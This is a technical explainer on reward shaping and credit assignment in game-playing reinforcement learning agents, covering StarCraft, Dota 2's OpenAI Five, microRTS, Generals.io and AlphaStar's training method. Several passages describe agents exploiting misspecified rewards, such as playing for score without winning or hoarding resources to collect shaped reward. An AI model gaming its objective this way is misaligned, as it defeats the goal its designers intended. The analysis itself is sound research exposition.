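An untrained agent clicks more or less at random, and some clicks pull workers off the minerals. The agent immediately starts losing about one point a second for each idle worker, so it soon learns to leave the workers alone. Training another worker earns nothing until the worker appears about 12 seconds later, and these agents learned from stretches of at most 40 decisions, or 14 seconds. Only about two minerals of the new worker's income fell within the same stretch as the order, and the value function had to estimate the rest.

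Combat can't raise this score. A marine is worth 50 points while it is alive and nothing after it dies, so an army helps the score only by protecting what the agent already owns. Even a perfect player would have no reason to win, because winning ends the game and stops further mining. The best plan is to mine the whole map and leave the enemy one building until time runs out. Vinyals and colleagues note that the score correlates to some extent with winning, but a correlation among players who are trying to win is weak evidence about how an agent trying to maximize the score would play.

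### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every position. When the agent moves from position $s$ to position $s'$, it receives the normal reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

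This addition doesn't change which policy is best, whatever the potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make a worse policy the best one in some task.

The reason is that the agent receives each position's potential on arrival and gives it back on leaving. Over a game of $N$ decisions, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

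The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't favour one policy over another, but the final potential depends on the agent's play and can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two exits, one worth 0 and the other 100. The first exit has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent collects 1,000 at the first and 110 at the second, so it learns to take the exit worth 0.

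The fix is to set the potential of the last position to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the agent normally gives back each potential on its next move, but at the end there is no next move. Grześ points out that cancelling the extra reward on the final move doesn't work, because the same imbalance can occur one position earlier. The last position is wherever the game stops, even if the designer cut it off. A 30-minute limit like the one in the 2017 experiments would therefore need a potential of zero at the cut-off.

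The cancellation also protects against endless loops. An agent that earns a bonus for every barracks it starts could start one, cancel it, and repeat. With a potential-based bonus, single steps of such a loop may still earn a reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop.

In StarCraft, two players learn against each other, so the best policy for one depends on the other's policy. Grześ reports that potential-based rewards still preserve the game's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The players can have different potentials, but each potential must again be zero in the final state.

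If a potential can't change the goal, its only benefit is faster learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose value estimates start from the potential. Shaping of this kind is a first guess at the value function. The policy gradient shows the same thing. Without discounting, the return from position $s_t$ becomes $z - \Phi(s_t)$, where $z$ is the result of the game, and the push on the chosen action is

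$$z - \Phi(s_t) - \tilde v(s_t)$$

The potential and the learned estimate $\tilde v$ add up to a single prediction, so the network only has to learn the potential's error.

The ideal potential would be the true value function. The extra reward for each action would then equal the change in the agent's expected result. Ordering the useful worker from the earlier example would immediately earn, on average, 0.02 more than an average action. Without that reward, the worker's benefit would be detectable only across thousands of noisy results. Nobody can write down the true value function for StarCraft, but an agent can try to learn it from games.

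### Paying for minerals and for score

Suppose the agent receives the win-loss reward $z$ plus a small amount $w$ for each mineral it gathers. Without discounting, the extra reward looks like potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to $w$ times the minerals gathered so far. But the agent keeps that sum when the game ends, so its return is $z + wM$, where $M$ is the total it gathered.

With $w = 0.001$, gathering 2,000 minerals is worth as much as turning a loss into a win. Sixteen workers gather that much in about two minutes, so the agent earns more by mining for three more minutes and losing than by winning now. With $w = 0.0001$, the agent would need 20,000 extra minerals to make up for a loss, which is hard to reach in a ten-minute game. The bonus still distorts the opening. A worker ordered at the start gathers about 576 minerals in ten minutes, which earns 0.058. If the worker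 raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, it adds only 0.02 to the expected win/loss reward, so the agent's incentive to build it is about four times too strong.

Rewarding changes in the difference between the two players' scores is better in some ways. The agent now earns reward for killing enemy units, and earns none for peaceful mining if the opponent mines equally fast. But if the agent keeps the reward from the final difference, it plays for the size of its victory or defeat as well as for the win. Suppose a losing agent's reward has a weight of 0.0002 per point of difference. It can defend and lose slowly, ending 3,000 points behind, or attack with everything. The attack has a 20% chance of winning and leaving it 1,000 points ahead, but otherwise it ends 8,000 behind.

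| Choice | Expected win-loss reward | Expected return with the score difference added |
|---|---|---|
| Defend and lose slowly | −1.00 | −1.60 |
| Attack with everything | −0.60 | −1.84 |

The extra reward makes the agent choose certain defeat over a one-in-five chance of winning. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the game would fix this, because the extra reward would then change the return of both choices by the same constant.

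A further problem arises if the designer uses a discount but rewards the plain change in score, as most people would. The safe reward is $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so the plain change $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ adds an extra $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$ at every step. This gives the agent a small reward for holding a high score, and the total grows the longer it holds it.

### The reward that trained OpenAI Five

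Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI Five's reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees don't apply. The designers wrote the list of rewards once, from their own knowledge of Dota 2, and afterwards made only small changes. These are some of the main weights:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
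| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

Unlike the StarCraft building of the same name, a Dota 2 barracks trains no units for the player. It stands in a team's base, and losing it strengthens the enemy's computer-controlled creatures. A kill carries a reward of −0.6 to reduce the total, because it also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. For the same reason, landing the killing blow on a creature carries −0.16, which leaves a total of about 0.4. For towers and barracks, the agent earns two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the rest when it falls, so an attack that damages a building without destroying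 it still earns some reward.

A hero keeps its reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, and the reward is not deducted at the end of the game. At the start of a match, collecting 830 gold therefore earns a hero as much reward as winning.

One reward term was meant to help the agent explore rather than to win. In training, the system assigned each hero to certain lanes, the paths along which the two sides' creatures meet, and penalized it 0.15 per second for leaving them until a randomly chosen time. A hero that spent a minute in the wrong lane early on lost about 9, nearly twice the reward for a win. The designers therefore decided where each hero should be for part of the opening.

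Three corrections adjust the raw rewards. The first makes the game zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so one team's gain is always the other's loss. OpenAI added it because two copies of the agent could otherwise both do well by gathering gold without fighting. If every hero on both sides gains 300 gold in a minute, each earns 1.8 before the correction and nothing after it. The correction also creates a penalty of 5 for losing, to match the reward of 5 for winning.

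Team spirit, a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, determines how much the heroes share. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

If one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, the hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06 at $\tau = 0.3$, while all five receive 0.2 at $\tau = 1$. Full sharing matches the real goal, since the team wins or loses together. But it makes each hero's reward depend on what the other four did, which adds noise while they are still learning to fight. OpenAI therefore started OpenAI Five at $\tau = 0.3$ and raised it to 1 during training.

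The remaining correction concerns the early game directly. Heroes grow so much stronger during a match that one who struggled to kill a single creature at the start may later kill many with one blow. Without an adjustment, most of the reward would come late and learning would concentrate there. The system therefore multiplies every reward except the one for the result by

$$0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}}$$

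where $T$ is the time since the match began. At 30 minutes the factor is $0.6^3 = 0.216$.

| Minute | Factor | Gold that earns as much as a win | Reward for destroying a barracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 830 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1,390 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 2,310 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 0.216 | 3,860 | 1.3 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 8,300 | 0.6 |

The factor roughly offsets snowballing. If a hero's income grows by two-thirds every ten minutes, its reward per minute from gold stays constant throughout the match. A unit of gold at the start counts for 4.6 times as much as one at minute 30. Weighting early gold more heavily makes sense because it has more time to pay for further growth, but the size of the ratio is the designers' guess.

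As the other rewards shrink, the win counts for more, which limits the temptation to prolong a game. Suppose a team can win at minute 30, but each of its heroes is earning 200 gold a minute more than the enemy's. Another minute of play gives each hero a reward of 0.26. With the 14-minute horizon that OpenAI Five used at the end of training, waiting that minute lowers the discounted reward for winning by 0.34, so the team should finish the game. At 300 gold a minute, each hero would gain 0.39, and the team would earn more by waiting.

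### Training on the result alone

To see how much the extra rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues trained a five-against-five agent on the win-loss reward only, with a horizon of an hour instead of the three minutes used with the full reward. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale a random agent has 0, a simple scripted bot has about 100, and a gap of 8.3 means the stronger side wins 80% of games. The agent thus beat the scripted bot consistently, which surprised its designers, but it needed far more games than the agent with the full reward to reach the same level.

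After watching its games, they judged that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. This pattern would appear if credit spread slowly backward from the end of the game. With a one-hour horizon, a win at minute 45 still has a weight of 0.44 at the start, so discounting wasn't the main obstacle. But $\lambda$ was 0.95, so the result influenced the opening almost entirely through a long chain of value predictions, and predictions near the end become accurate first. The observation is informal, though, and the two agents differed in horizon as well as reward.

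OpenAI had earlier tried the same thing with one hero on each side. Learning from the result alone was about ten times slower, and progress stalled for a while midway. The agent reached a rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional, while OpenAI's best one-against-one agent had 90. These ratings are evidently on a different scale from the five-against-five ones, where a simple script already has 100. The 20-point gap also reflects a difference in computing power, since the win-loss run used 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, while the main one-against-one system used 60,000 cores and 256 graphics processors.

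Creep blocking, an opening skill, turned out not to need its own reward. A hero walks in front of its own team's creatures to slow them down, so that the first fight takes place closer to home. OpenAI's one-against-one agent learned this with a special reward, but a two-against-two agent later learned it without one, after a team member left it training while on holiday.

### Learning from two rewards at once

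By default, microRTS also rewards only the result, but agents often need extra rewards to get started, according to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026). In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) tried to use shaped rewards to speed up learning without changing the agent's goal. They trained two agents on the same games, an auxiliary agent that learned from shaped rewards and a main agent that learned only from the true reward, and kept the main agent.

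At first, the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions. It soon learns to gather and fight, so the main agent has successes to learn from. After a set period, the auxiliary agent's share falls steadily, and in most versions it reaches zero, so the main agent plays alone. Because the main agent learns from actions the auxiliary agent chose, the method reweights each action by how likely the main agent would have been to choose it. Clipping this weight keeps a few unusual actions from dominating the learning.

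The experiments used three tasks:

- In LearnToAttack, the agent has to cross the map and earns 1 for each attack. The shaped reward also pays for getting closer to the enemy base.
- In ProduceCombatUnits, the true reward is 1 per combat unit. The shaped reward pays 7 per unit, plus 1 for each building and for each load the agent harvests or returns.
- In DefeatRandomEnemy, the true reward is the result of a full game against an opponent that acts at random but is five times as likely to choose to attack, harvest or return resources. The shaped reward adds pay for workers, units, buildings, attacks and the distance to the enemy.

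Each figure below is the average true reward over ten training runs. "Skipping" means an agent ignores batches of games in which it earned no reward. Huang and Ontañón added it because they suspected that too many such batches made the main agent settle on a poor policy too soon.

| Training method | LearnToAttack | ProduceCombatUnits | DefeatRandomEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
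| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, slow handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Slow handover with skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Action guidance, fast handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Fast handover with skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Auxiliary agent keeps half the actions | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |

The agents that learned from the true reward alone never got started on the harder tasks. Shaping solved that problem in ProduceCombatUnits, but it taught the agents to harvest every resource on the map before they built any army. Harvesting earns reward quickly and easily, so they probably learned it first and looked for other rewards only when the resources ran out. An agent with a fast handover learned to harvest and build at the same time. In a typical game it had three combat units by step 890, whereas the agent with shaped rewards had them at step 1,410.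 Their scores in the table are almost the same because units count equally whenever they appear. The difference could decide a game against an opponent that attacked early.

In the full game, some agents with shaped rewards concentrated on harvesting and producing units, and one typical agent had still not won at step 6,000. With a slow handover and skipping, the main agent usually learned to attack early with its workers and was close to winning by step 440. Attacking early is a good way to beat an opponent that acts almost at random, but we can learn little from this result about long-term investment, since the best plan is to invest very little.

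The comparison of agents with and without skipping was inconclusive. In the full game, skipping raised the slow handover's average result from 0.11 to 0.52, but each average has a spread of 0.35 across runs. In ProduceCombatUnits, skipping rescued the fast handover but worsened the slow one. It did not help agents that learned from the true reward alone.

The speed of the handover matters too. A slow handover did best in the full game, but in ProduceCombatUnits the agent still harvested everything first. With a fast handover, the agent dropped that habit but failed to learn the full game. Longer guidance makes the true reward easier to find, but the agent also picks up more of the auxiliary agent's behavior.

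*Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports a related problem with agents that kept their shaped rewards throughout training. Runs with nearly the same final shaped return sometimes had drastically different win-loss returns. In one comparison, a network design earned a much higher shaped return than another but had a similar win record. Shaped return can therefore rise steadily while the agent gets no better at winning. Even with shaping, the best agent won 91% of its games against the scripted and search-based opponents in the test.

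Designers can also make the reward for winning or losing large compared with the other rewards. *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) gives a microRTS agent +10 for a win and −10 for a loss on top of its shaped rewards. This makes losing with a good economy less attractive, but whether 10 is enough depends on how much shaped reward the agent can collect in a long game.

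Another approach, described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), is to reduce the extra rewards to zero during training, so that by the end the agent optimises the original goal whatever the extra rewards were. Goodfriend's competition-winning microRTS agent suits this approach because it has a separate value function for each kind of reward, so the designer can shift weight between rewards without retraining those functions.

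But restoring the goal doesn't undo what the agent has learned. If the shaped rewards have taught it to play one opening in 19 games out of 20, it needs about 103,000 games, by the earlier calculation, to notice that the other opening wins 52% of the time instead of 50%. If the exploration bonus has also fallen by then, the agent may never try the better opening often enough to notice the difference.

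### How long the head start lasts

The most successful agent so far to learn a real-time strategy game from the result alone plays Generals.io, a browser game on a grid of at most 23 by 23 squares. Each player starts with a general and wins by capturing the opponent's. Players see only squares near their own territory. The game has no workers and only one kind of unit, but early advantages still snowball. Every square a player owns adds a unit every 50 turns. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every other turn, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to replace them.

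In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained their agent for seven days on four GPUs. It played only against its current self and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder and beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

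Straka and colleagues also measured the effect of shaping. They trained four agents with potential-based rewards and four without, each on one graphics processor. After 24 hours, the agents with shaping led by 150 Elo points on average, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, or 63% of games, and the best agent without shaping was ahead of two of the four that had it. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much play, and its designers suspect that the gap would shrink further at that scale, though they haven't tested this.

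An earlier Generals.io agent by Straka and Schmid, trained with much less computing power, benefited more from shaping. With potential-based shaping, it won 71.9% of games against a version without shaping, which had settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Potential-based rewards don't change which strategies are best, so shaping must have helped by steering learning towards a better one. The same problem can arise in StarCraft openings, where an agent can learn to rush before it learns to use a large economy.

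The win-loss reward is also easier to learn from in Generals.io than in StarCraft. Generals.io games last about 730 turns in self-play, less than half the number of decisions in a ten-minute StarCraft game. The simulator is also far faster, running over 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor when the moves are random, while in 2017 StarCraft II ran at 200 to 700 frames a second on a single processor thread. Even so, the agent couldn't start with full-size games, because a random policy almost never captures the enemy general. Straka and colleagues first placed the generals a few squares apart and moved them farther apart as the agent improved.

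Shaping therefore seems most useful when experience is hard to gather or the agent has yet to win a game. When experience is easy to gather, a designer can accept slower learning and use a reward that can't encourage the wrong behavior. Potential-based shaping avoids this trade-off in principle, but the designer still has to choose a potential that roughly guides the agent toward winning, and a bad one can slow learning.

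Hand-written rewards can also contain ordinary mistakes. OpenAI found that a bug had given its Dota 2 agents a large penalty for reaching level 25, then the highest level a hero could reach. The agents had beaten good human players despite the bug.

Some researchers see the changed objective as an advantage. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (2023) reports that extra rewards can make an agent pursue goals the rules don't mention, such as moving its units efficiently, and that shaping helped agents learn policies that generalise better. This suits a designer who wants a particular style of play. If the agent only needs to win, the extra goal is a drawback, and a larger one against stronger opponents. An agent that builds slightly too many workers can still beat a scripted bot, but a strong opponent will attack while the agent's army is small.

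AlphaStar's designers rewarded their agent for following human players' build orders, so they didn't have to decide how much reward to give for a mineral or a marine.

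## How did AlphaStar learn good openings from a win-or-loss reward?

AlphaStar learned its openings by copying human players, not from the win-loss reward, and its training then penalised it for straying far from what those players did. The reward only had to favour the openings that won and improve the play that followed them. When DeepMind announced the final version in October 2019, it wrote that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in such a complex game, even with strong self-play and a varied league of opponents.

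### Why an agent gives up on aircraft

Vinyals and colleagues describe a problem in which an agent skilled with ground units never learns to use aircraft. As an invented example, suppose the agent wins 50% of its games with a ground army and 30% with aircraft, but would win 60% with aircraft after long practice. By the test used earlier, about 90 games with each army are enough to show that the agent does worse with aircraft, but learning to control them takes far more. The policy gradient therefore steers the agent away from aircraft before it can learn to use them well.

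Once the agent builds aircraft in only one game in a thousand, it needs 10 million games to get 10,000 games of practice with them. The most experienced agents in the first AlphaStar league, which DeepMind described in January 2019, played up to 200 years of StarCraft, or about 10 million ten-minute games.

The usual bonus for random play helps little, because it makes the agent try odd individual actions instead of whole strategies. In its October announcement, DeepMind described the result as a vicious cycle in which reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve, and the others look weaker and weaker because the agent has stopped practising them. The agent could neglect economic openings in the same way.

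### Imitating 971,000 games

AlphaStar's designers first trained one network for each race to imitate players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, using replays of their games. At each step of a replay, the network received what the player could see and gave probabilities for each part of the next order: its type, the units to carry it out, its target and the time until the next look at the game. Training raised the probability of what the player actually did.

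Imitation learning has no credit assignment problem because the network gets an immediate correction for every decision, regardless of who won. A ten-minute game provides only one win-loss reward but more than a thousand examples to imitate.

However, the network also copies the players' mistakes. To reduce this, the designers trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss matches, this raised its win rate against "elite", the strongest built-in computer player that doesn't cheat, from 87% to 96%.

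Irpan, a machine learning researcher, argues in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019) that there is usually no reason to give up the head start from imitating human games, unless the research is about learning without it. He notes that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo also began with imitation, and that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, came later.

### A penalty for drifting away

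Reinforcement learning could quickly undo this head start by dropping every strategy that looks weak at first. AlphaStar therefore paid a penalty throughout training whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitating network. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If $p(a)$ is the imitating network's probability for action $a$ and $\pi(a)$ is the agent's current one, a common form is

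$$D = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the imitating network starts an aircraft factory 10% of the time in some position. If the agent's probability has fallen to 5%, the divergence is 0.02. At 0.1%, it is 0.37, about 18 times as much. The agent is therefore penalised only slightly for shifting towards what wins, but heavily for abandoning a human option altogether.

Like the shaped rewards in the previous section, this penalty changes the agent's objective. If the best way to play is very different from how people play, the penalty discourages the agent from learning it.

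### Telling the agent which strategy to play

The designers also summarized the player's strategy in each replay as a statistic called $z$. It contains the build order of 20 buildings and units, and a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any point in the game. The network receives $z$ as an extra input, so it can play a rush or an economic opening depending on which one $z$ describes. In 10% of the imitation training, the designers set $z$ to zero so that the network also learned to play without a specified strategy.

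During reinforcement learning, the main agents often received a $z$ from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra rewards for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the human built two workers, then a supply depot, then a barracks, and the agent built a worker, then a supply depot, then two barracks. Removing one worker and adding a barracks at the end turns the human's sequence into the agent's, so the distance is 2. For the rest of $z$, the reward depended on the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ between two lists. If the human had marines, tanks and an armour upgrade, and the agent had marines and aircraft, the distance is 3.

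These rewards make it much easier to try an unfamiliar opening. If an agent without $z$ picks each of the 20 items of an unusual build order with a probability of 10%, it will complete the whole order once in $10^{20}$ games on average. If $z$ specifies the order and the agent gets each item right 90% of the time, it will complete the order in 12% of its games. The agent can then use the win-loss reward to evaluate the opening as a whole. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) adds that human data matter most at the start of a game, when the agent gets little feedback from combat.

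Each type of extra reward is switched on with a probability of 25%, so in many games the agent plays mainly to win. It also trains in games without $z$, where it can choose its own strategy. It also played without $z$ against people on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking system.

The agent has a separate value function for each type of reward, so it compares the result of the game only with its prediction of the result. A single value function would have to predict the sum of the result and the build-order rewards, and any error in predicting the build-order rewards would add noise to the updates that train the agent to win.

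### The learning rule, worked through five decisions

AlphaStar learns from games that a slightly older version of itself played. The programs that play the games fetch new parameters every ten seconds, and the learner uses each recorded decision twice, so by then the policy has changed. For the policy update, AlphaStar corrects for this with V-trace, a method that weights each decision by

$$\rho_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)},\ 1\right)$$

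An action that the current policy would choose half as often as the old policy did gets half the weight. No weight can exceed 1, as in action guidance.

V-trace also shrinks what it passes back from later decisions by the same ratios, which multiply from one decision to the next. If every action is 80% as likely as before, the effect of an event 50 decisions later shrinks to about 0.00001 of its size. This is a particular problem in StarCraft because many different orders have practically the same effect, so a ratio can be small even when the agent's behaviour has hardly changed. The designers reduced the problem by correcting separately for the type of action, the delay and the remaining parts of the order.

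AlphaStar trained its value function with plain TD($\lambda$), without the off-policy correction. This biases the values slightly towards the older policy's results but makes them less noisy.

The remaining part, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), is new in AlphaStar. It follows a game forward for as long as the agent plays at least as well as its own average, and replaces the rest with a prediction:

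$$G^U_t = r_{t+1} + \begin{cases} G^U_{t+1} & \text{if } q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \ge v(s_{t+1}) \\ v(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

AlphaStar estimates an action's value, $q$, as the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next position. The win-or-loss reward is zero until the game ends, so an action counts as good if the predicted result doesn't fall after it. Training makes each action more or less likely in proportion to $\rho_t(G^U_t - v(s_t))$. Here $v(s_t)$ is the predicted value of the current position, and $G^U_t$ is the upgoing return, which follows the actual game for as long as the later actions count as good and then uses the predicted value instead. The weight $\rho_t$ corrects for the game having been played by an older version of the policy.

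The table uses the last five decisions of a lost game as an example. The first three improve the agent's position, the fourth is a blunder and the fifth ends the game. The last three columns show how strongly training pushes the probability of each action up or down. The fourth column assumes that each action is now 80% as likely as it was during the game, and the other two assume that the policy has not changed.

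| Decision | Value before it | V-trace | V-trace, actions now 80% as likely | UPGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.28 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −1.05 | −0.40 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −1.15 | −0.60 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −1.30 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.72 | −0.90 |

The UPGO column is easiest to work out backward from decision 5. That decision leads to the loss, so its return is −1 and its push is −1 − (−0.10) = −0.90. Because decision 5 made things worse, the return for decision 4 stops at the prediction just before decision 5, −0.10, and the push is −0.10 − 0.30 = −0.40. Decision 4 was the blunder, so the return for decision 3 stops at the prediction just before decision 4, 0.30. Decisions 2 and 3 were good, so decisions 1 and 2 also get a return of 0.30.

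V-trace makes all five actions less likely because the agent lost. UPGO makes the first three more likely and only the blunder and the action after it less likely. Over many games, V-trace would also learn to favor the first three actions, because positions like the one after decision 3 often lead to wins.

UPGO can also reward a bad action, because it is optimistic by design and credits an action with the best result that followed it. Suppose the agent had won from the position after the blunder. Decision 5 would then raise the value from −0.10 to +1, so the return for decision 4 would be +1 and the blunder would get a push of +0.70.

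AlphaStar's upgoing policy update probably does little to carry the final result back to the opening. Early in an even game, the value estimates hardly change, and the small changes are mostly error. If the estimates are equally likely to rise or fall at each decision, a return extends past only one further decision on average before a fall stops it. Even if 95% of the changes were rises, it would extend past an average of 19 decisions, or about seven seconds of play. Credit for the opening still has to come mostly through the value function.

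### A value function that sees both sides

During training, AlphaStar's value function also received the opponent's observations, which the policy never saw. This is fair because an agent needs only its policy to play, so the designers could discard the value function before the games against people.

Suppose the opponent is secretly preparing an attack that leaves the agent a 20% chance of winning. A value function given only the agent's side of the game may still predict an even game, with a value of 0. If the agent then loses, every decision it made in the meantime gets a push of −1, including the sensible ones. A value function given both sides predicts −0.6 as soon as the opponent prepares the attack, so a loss gives those decisions a push of only −0.4, and they are blamed less for the hidden attack.

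As a side effect, this value function doesn't rise when the agent scouts the attack, because the attack was already in its input. The agent gets credit for scouting only later, when its response improves its chances of winning.

### What the ablations measured

Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts in ablations, experiments that remove or add one component at a time. The first set measures the effect of using human data. Each row adds to the one before, except the second, which involves no reinforcement learning. On the same Elo scale, a player that never acts has a rating of 0, the weakest built-in computer player 418 and the elite one 603.

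| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with the statistic $z$ | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. Starting reinforcement learning from the network trained to imitate humans gained only 84 points over imitation alone, but adding the penalty for departing from human play raised the gain to 464. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore appeared only when the agent had to stay close to human play. The likely reason, as in the problem with aircraft, is that an unrestricted agent soon drops most of what it copied.

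The second set tested the learning rule by training an agent against ten fixed opponents. With V-trace alone, it won 49% of its games. Adding TD($\lambda$) raised this to 73%, and then adding UPGO raised it to 82%. Without the opponent's observations, the complete method won 22%. The extra information made a larger difference than either change to the learning rule.

All these experiments used one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and 10 billion training steps, which take a little over two days at AlphaStar's usual speed. The full training ran for 44 days, and an agent without human data might have improved a lot in the remaining six weeks. OpenAI Five got past this stage without human games, but it received rewards for gold and kills.

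The ablations also don't isolate the opening. Imitation teaches the agent to control units as well as choose buildings, the penalty applies to every kind of action, and $z$ describes units that appear late in the game. Nobody has published a test that combines human openings with self-taught play afterward, so the evidence that AlphaStar inherited its openings from people is indirect. It comes from how the agent learned and how poorly it did without human data.

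### How much came from the opponents

The value of an opening depends on the opponents, so the league also affected which openings the agents kept using. AlphaStar trained three kinds of agents for each race. Main agents played mostly against themselves and past agents, with more games against those that beat them. Main exploiters played against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. Exploiters periodically restarted from the imitating network, which brought human openings back into the league.

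In the ablations, the main agent reached a rating of 1,540 when it trained against a mixture of opponents without exploiters. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Pure self-play reached 1,519, but the self-play agent forgot what it had learned earlier. On average over training, it won only 46% of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with 71% for the agent that played the mixture.

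### What training changed

Reinforcement learning changed AlphaStar's strength far more clearly than its openings. The agents trained by imitation were rated 3,544 to 3,947 on Battle.net, and the final agents were rated 5,835 to 6,275.

The best account of changing strategies is of the January 2019 version, whose league gave up early rushes and came to favour an opening with extra workers, but DeepMind published no worker counts for it. For the final version, Vinyals and colleagues charted how the mix of Protoss units changed over the 44 days of training, but left out workers to make the chart clearer. How much reinforcement learning changed the number of workers is therefore unknown.

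*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander, a later Terran agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai that follows AlphaStar's main ideas. The paper compares 400 games played by the agent trained by imitation with 400 human games on the same map. In both sets, players usually built three command centres and five barracks, and the numbers of workers had similar distributions, so reinforcement learning started from an essentially human economy.

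The two professional players who faced the agent after its reinforcement learning remarked on its attention to the long-term economy, with constant raids and expansion. It also used large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, in a way people rarely do, and some players copied this.

SCC also provides a rare measurement of how much the choice of strategy matters. When the agent received different human strategies through $z$ and played against a copy that chose freely, its win rate ranged from 35% to 65%. A few hundred games are enough to detect a ten-point gap, so differences this large are easy to learn from. However, the win rates depend on the agent's skill with each strategy as well as the strategy's merit, and the agent only partly followed its instructions.

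Further training can also narrow the range of strategies. AlphaStar's Protoss agent trained by imitation could build every unit. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) analysed AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its final Zerg agent built only four kinds of unit (apart from workers and the like) in all its games against other Zerg players.

### What later agents needed

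Han and colleagues at Tencent built TStarBot-X to find out whether AlphaStar's training method works with less computing power. The table compares the three systems. AlphaStar trained twelve agents at once, and the speeds shown are for a single main agent.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Match-ups in training | all three races, four maps | Zerg against Zerg, one map | Terran against Terran, one map |
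| Decisions processed per second | 50,000 | 6,720 | 800 |
| Days of league training | 44 | 57 | 58 |

When Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's league with about one-thirtieth of its total processing speed, their league kept improving but settled on very few strategies. In several attempts, the main agent switched within days to one of two early Zerg attacks. It had limited practice, so it presumably perfected the strategy that brought wins soonest. The exploiters could not help because they were too weak after each restart to catch up with the main agent.

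Han and colleagues added several kinds of human guidance. They trained six versions of the imitating network, each on replays selected for one unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these versions. They also wrote rules for a few critical moments, such as preparing anti-air defences after seeing enemy aircraft. The rules address sparse feedback at these moments, when the right response may be a single action among thousands.

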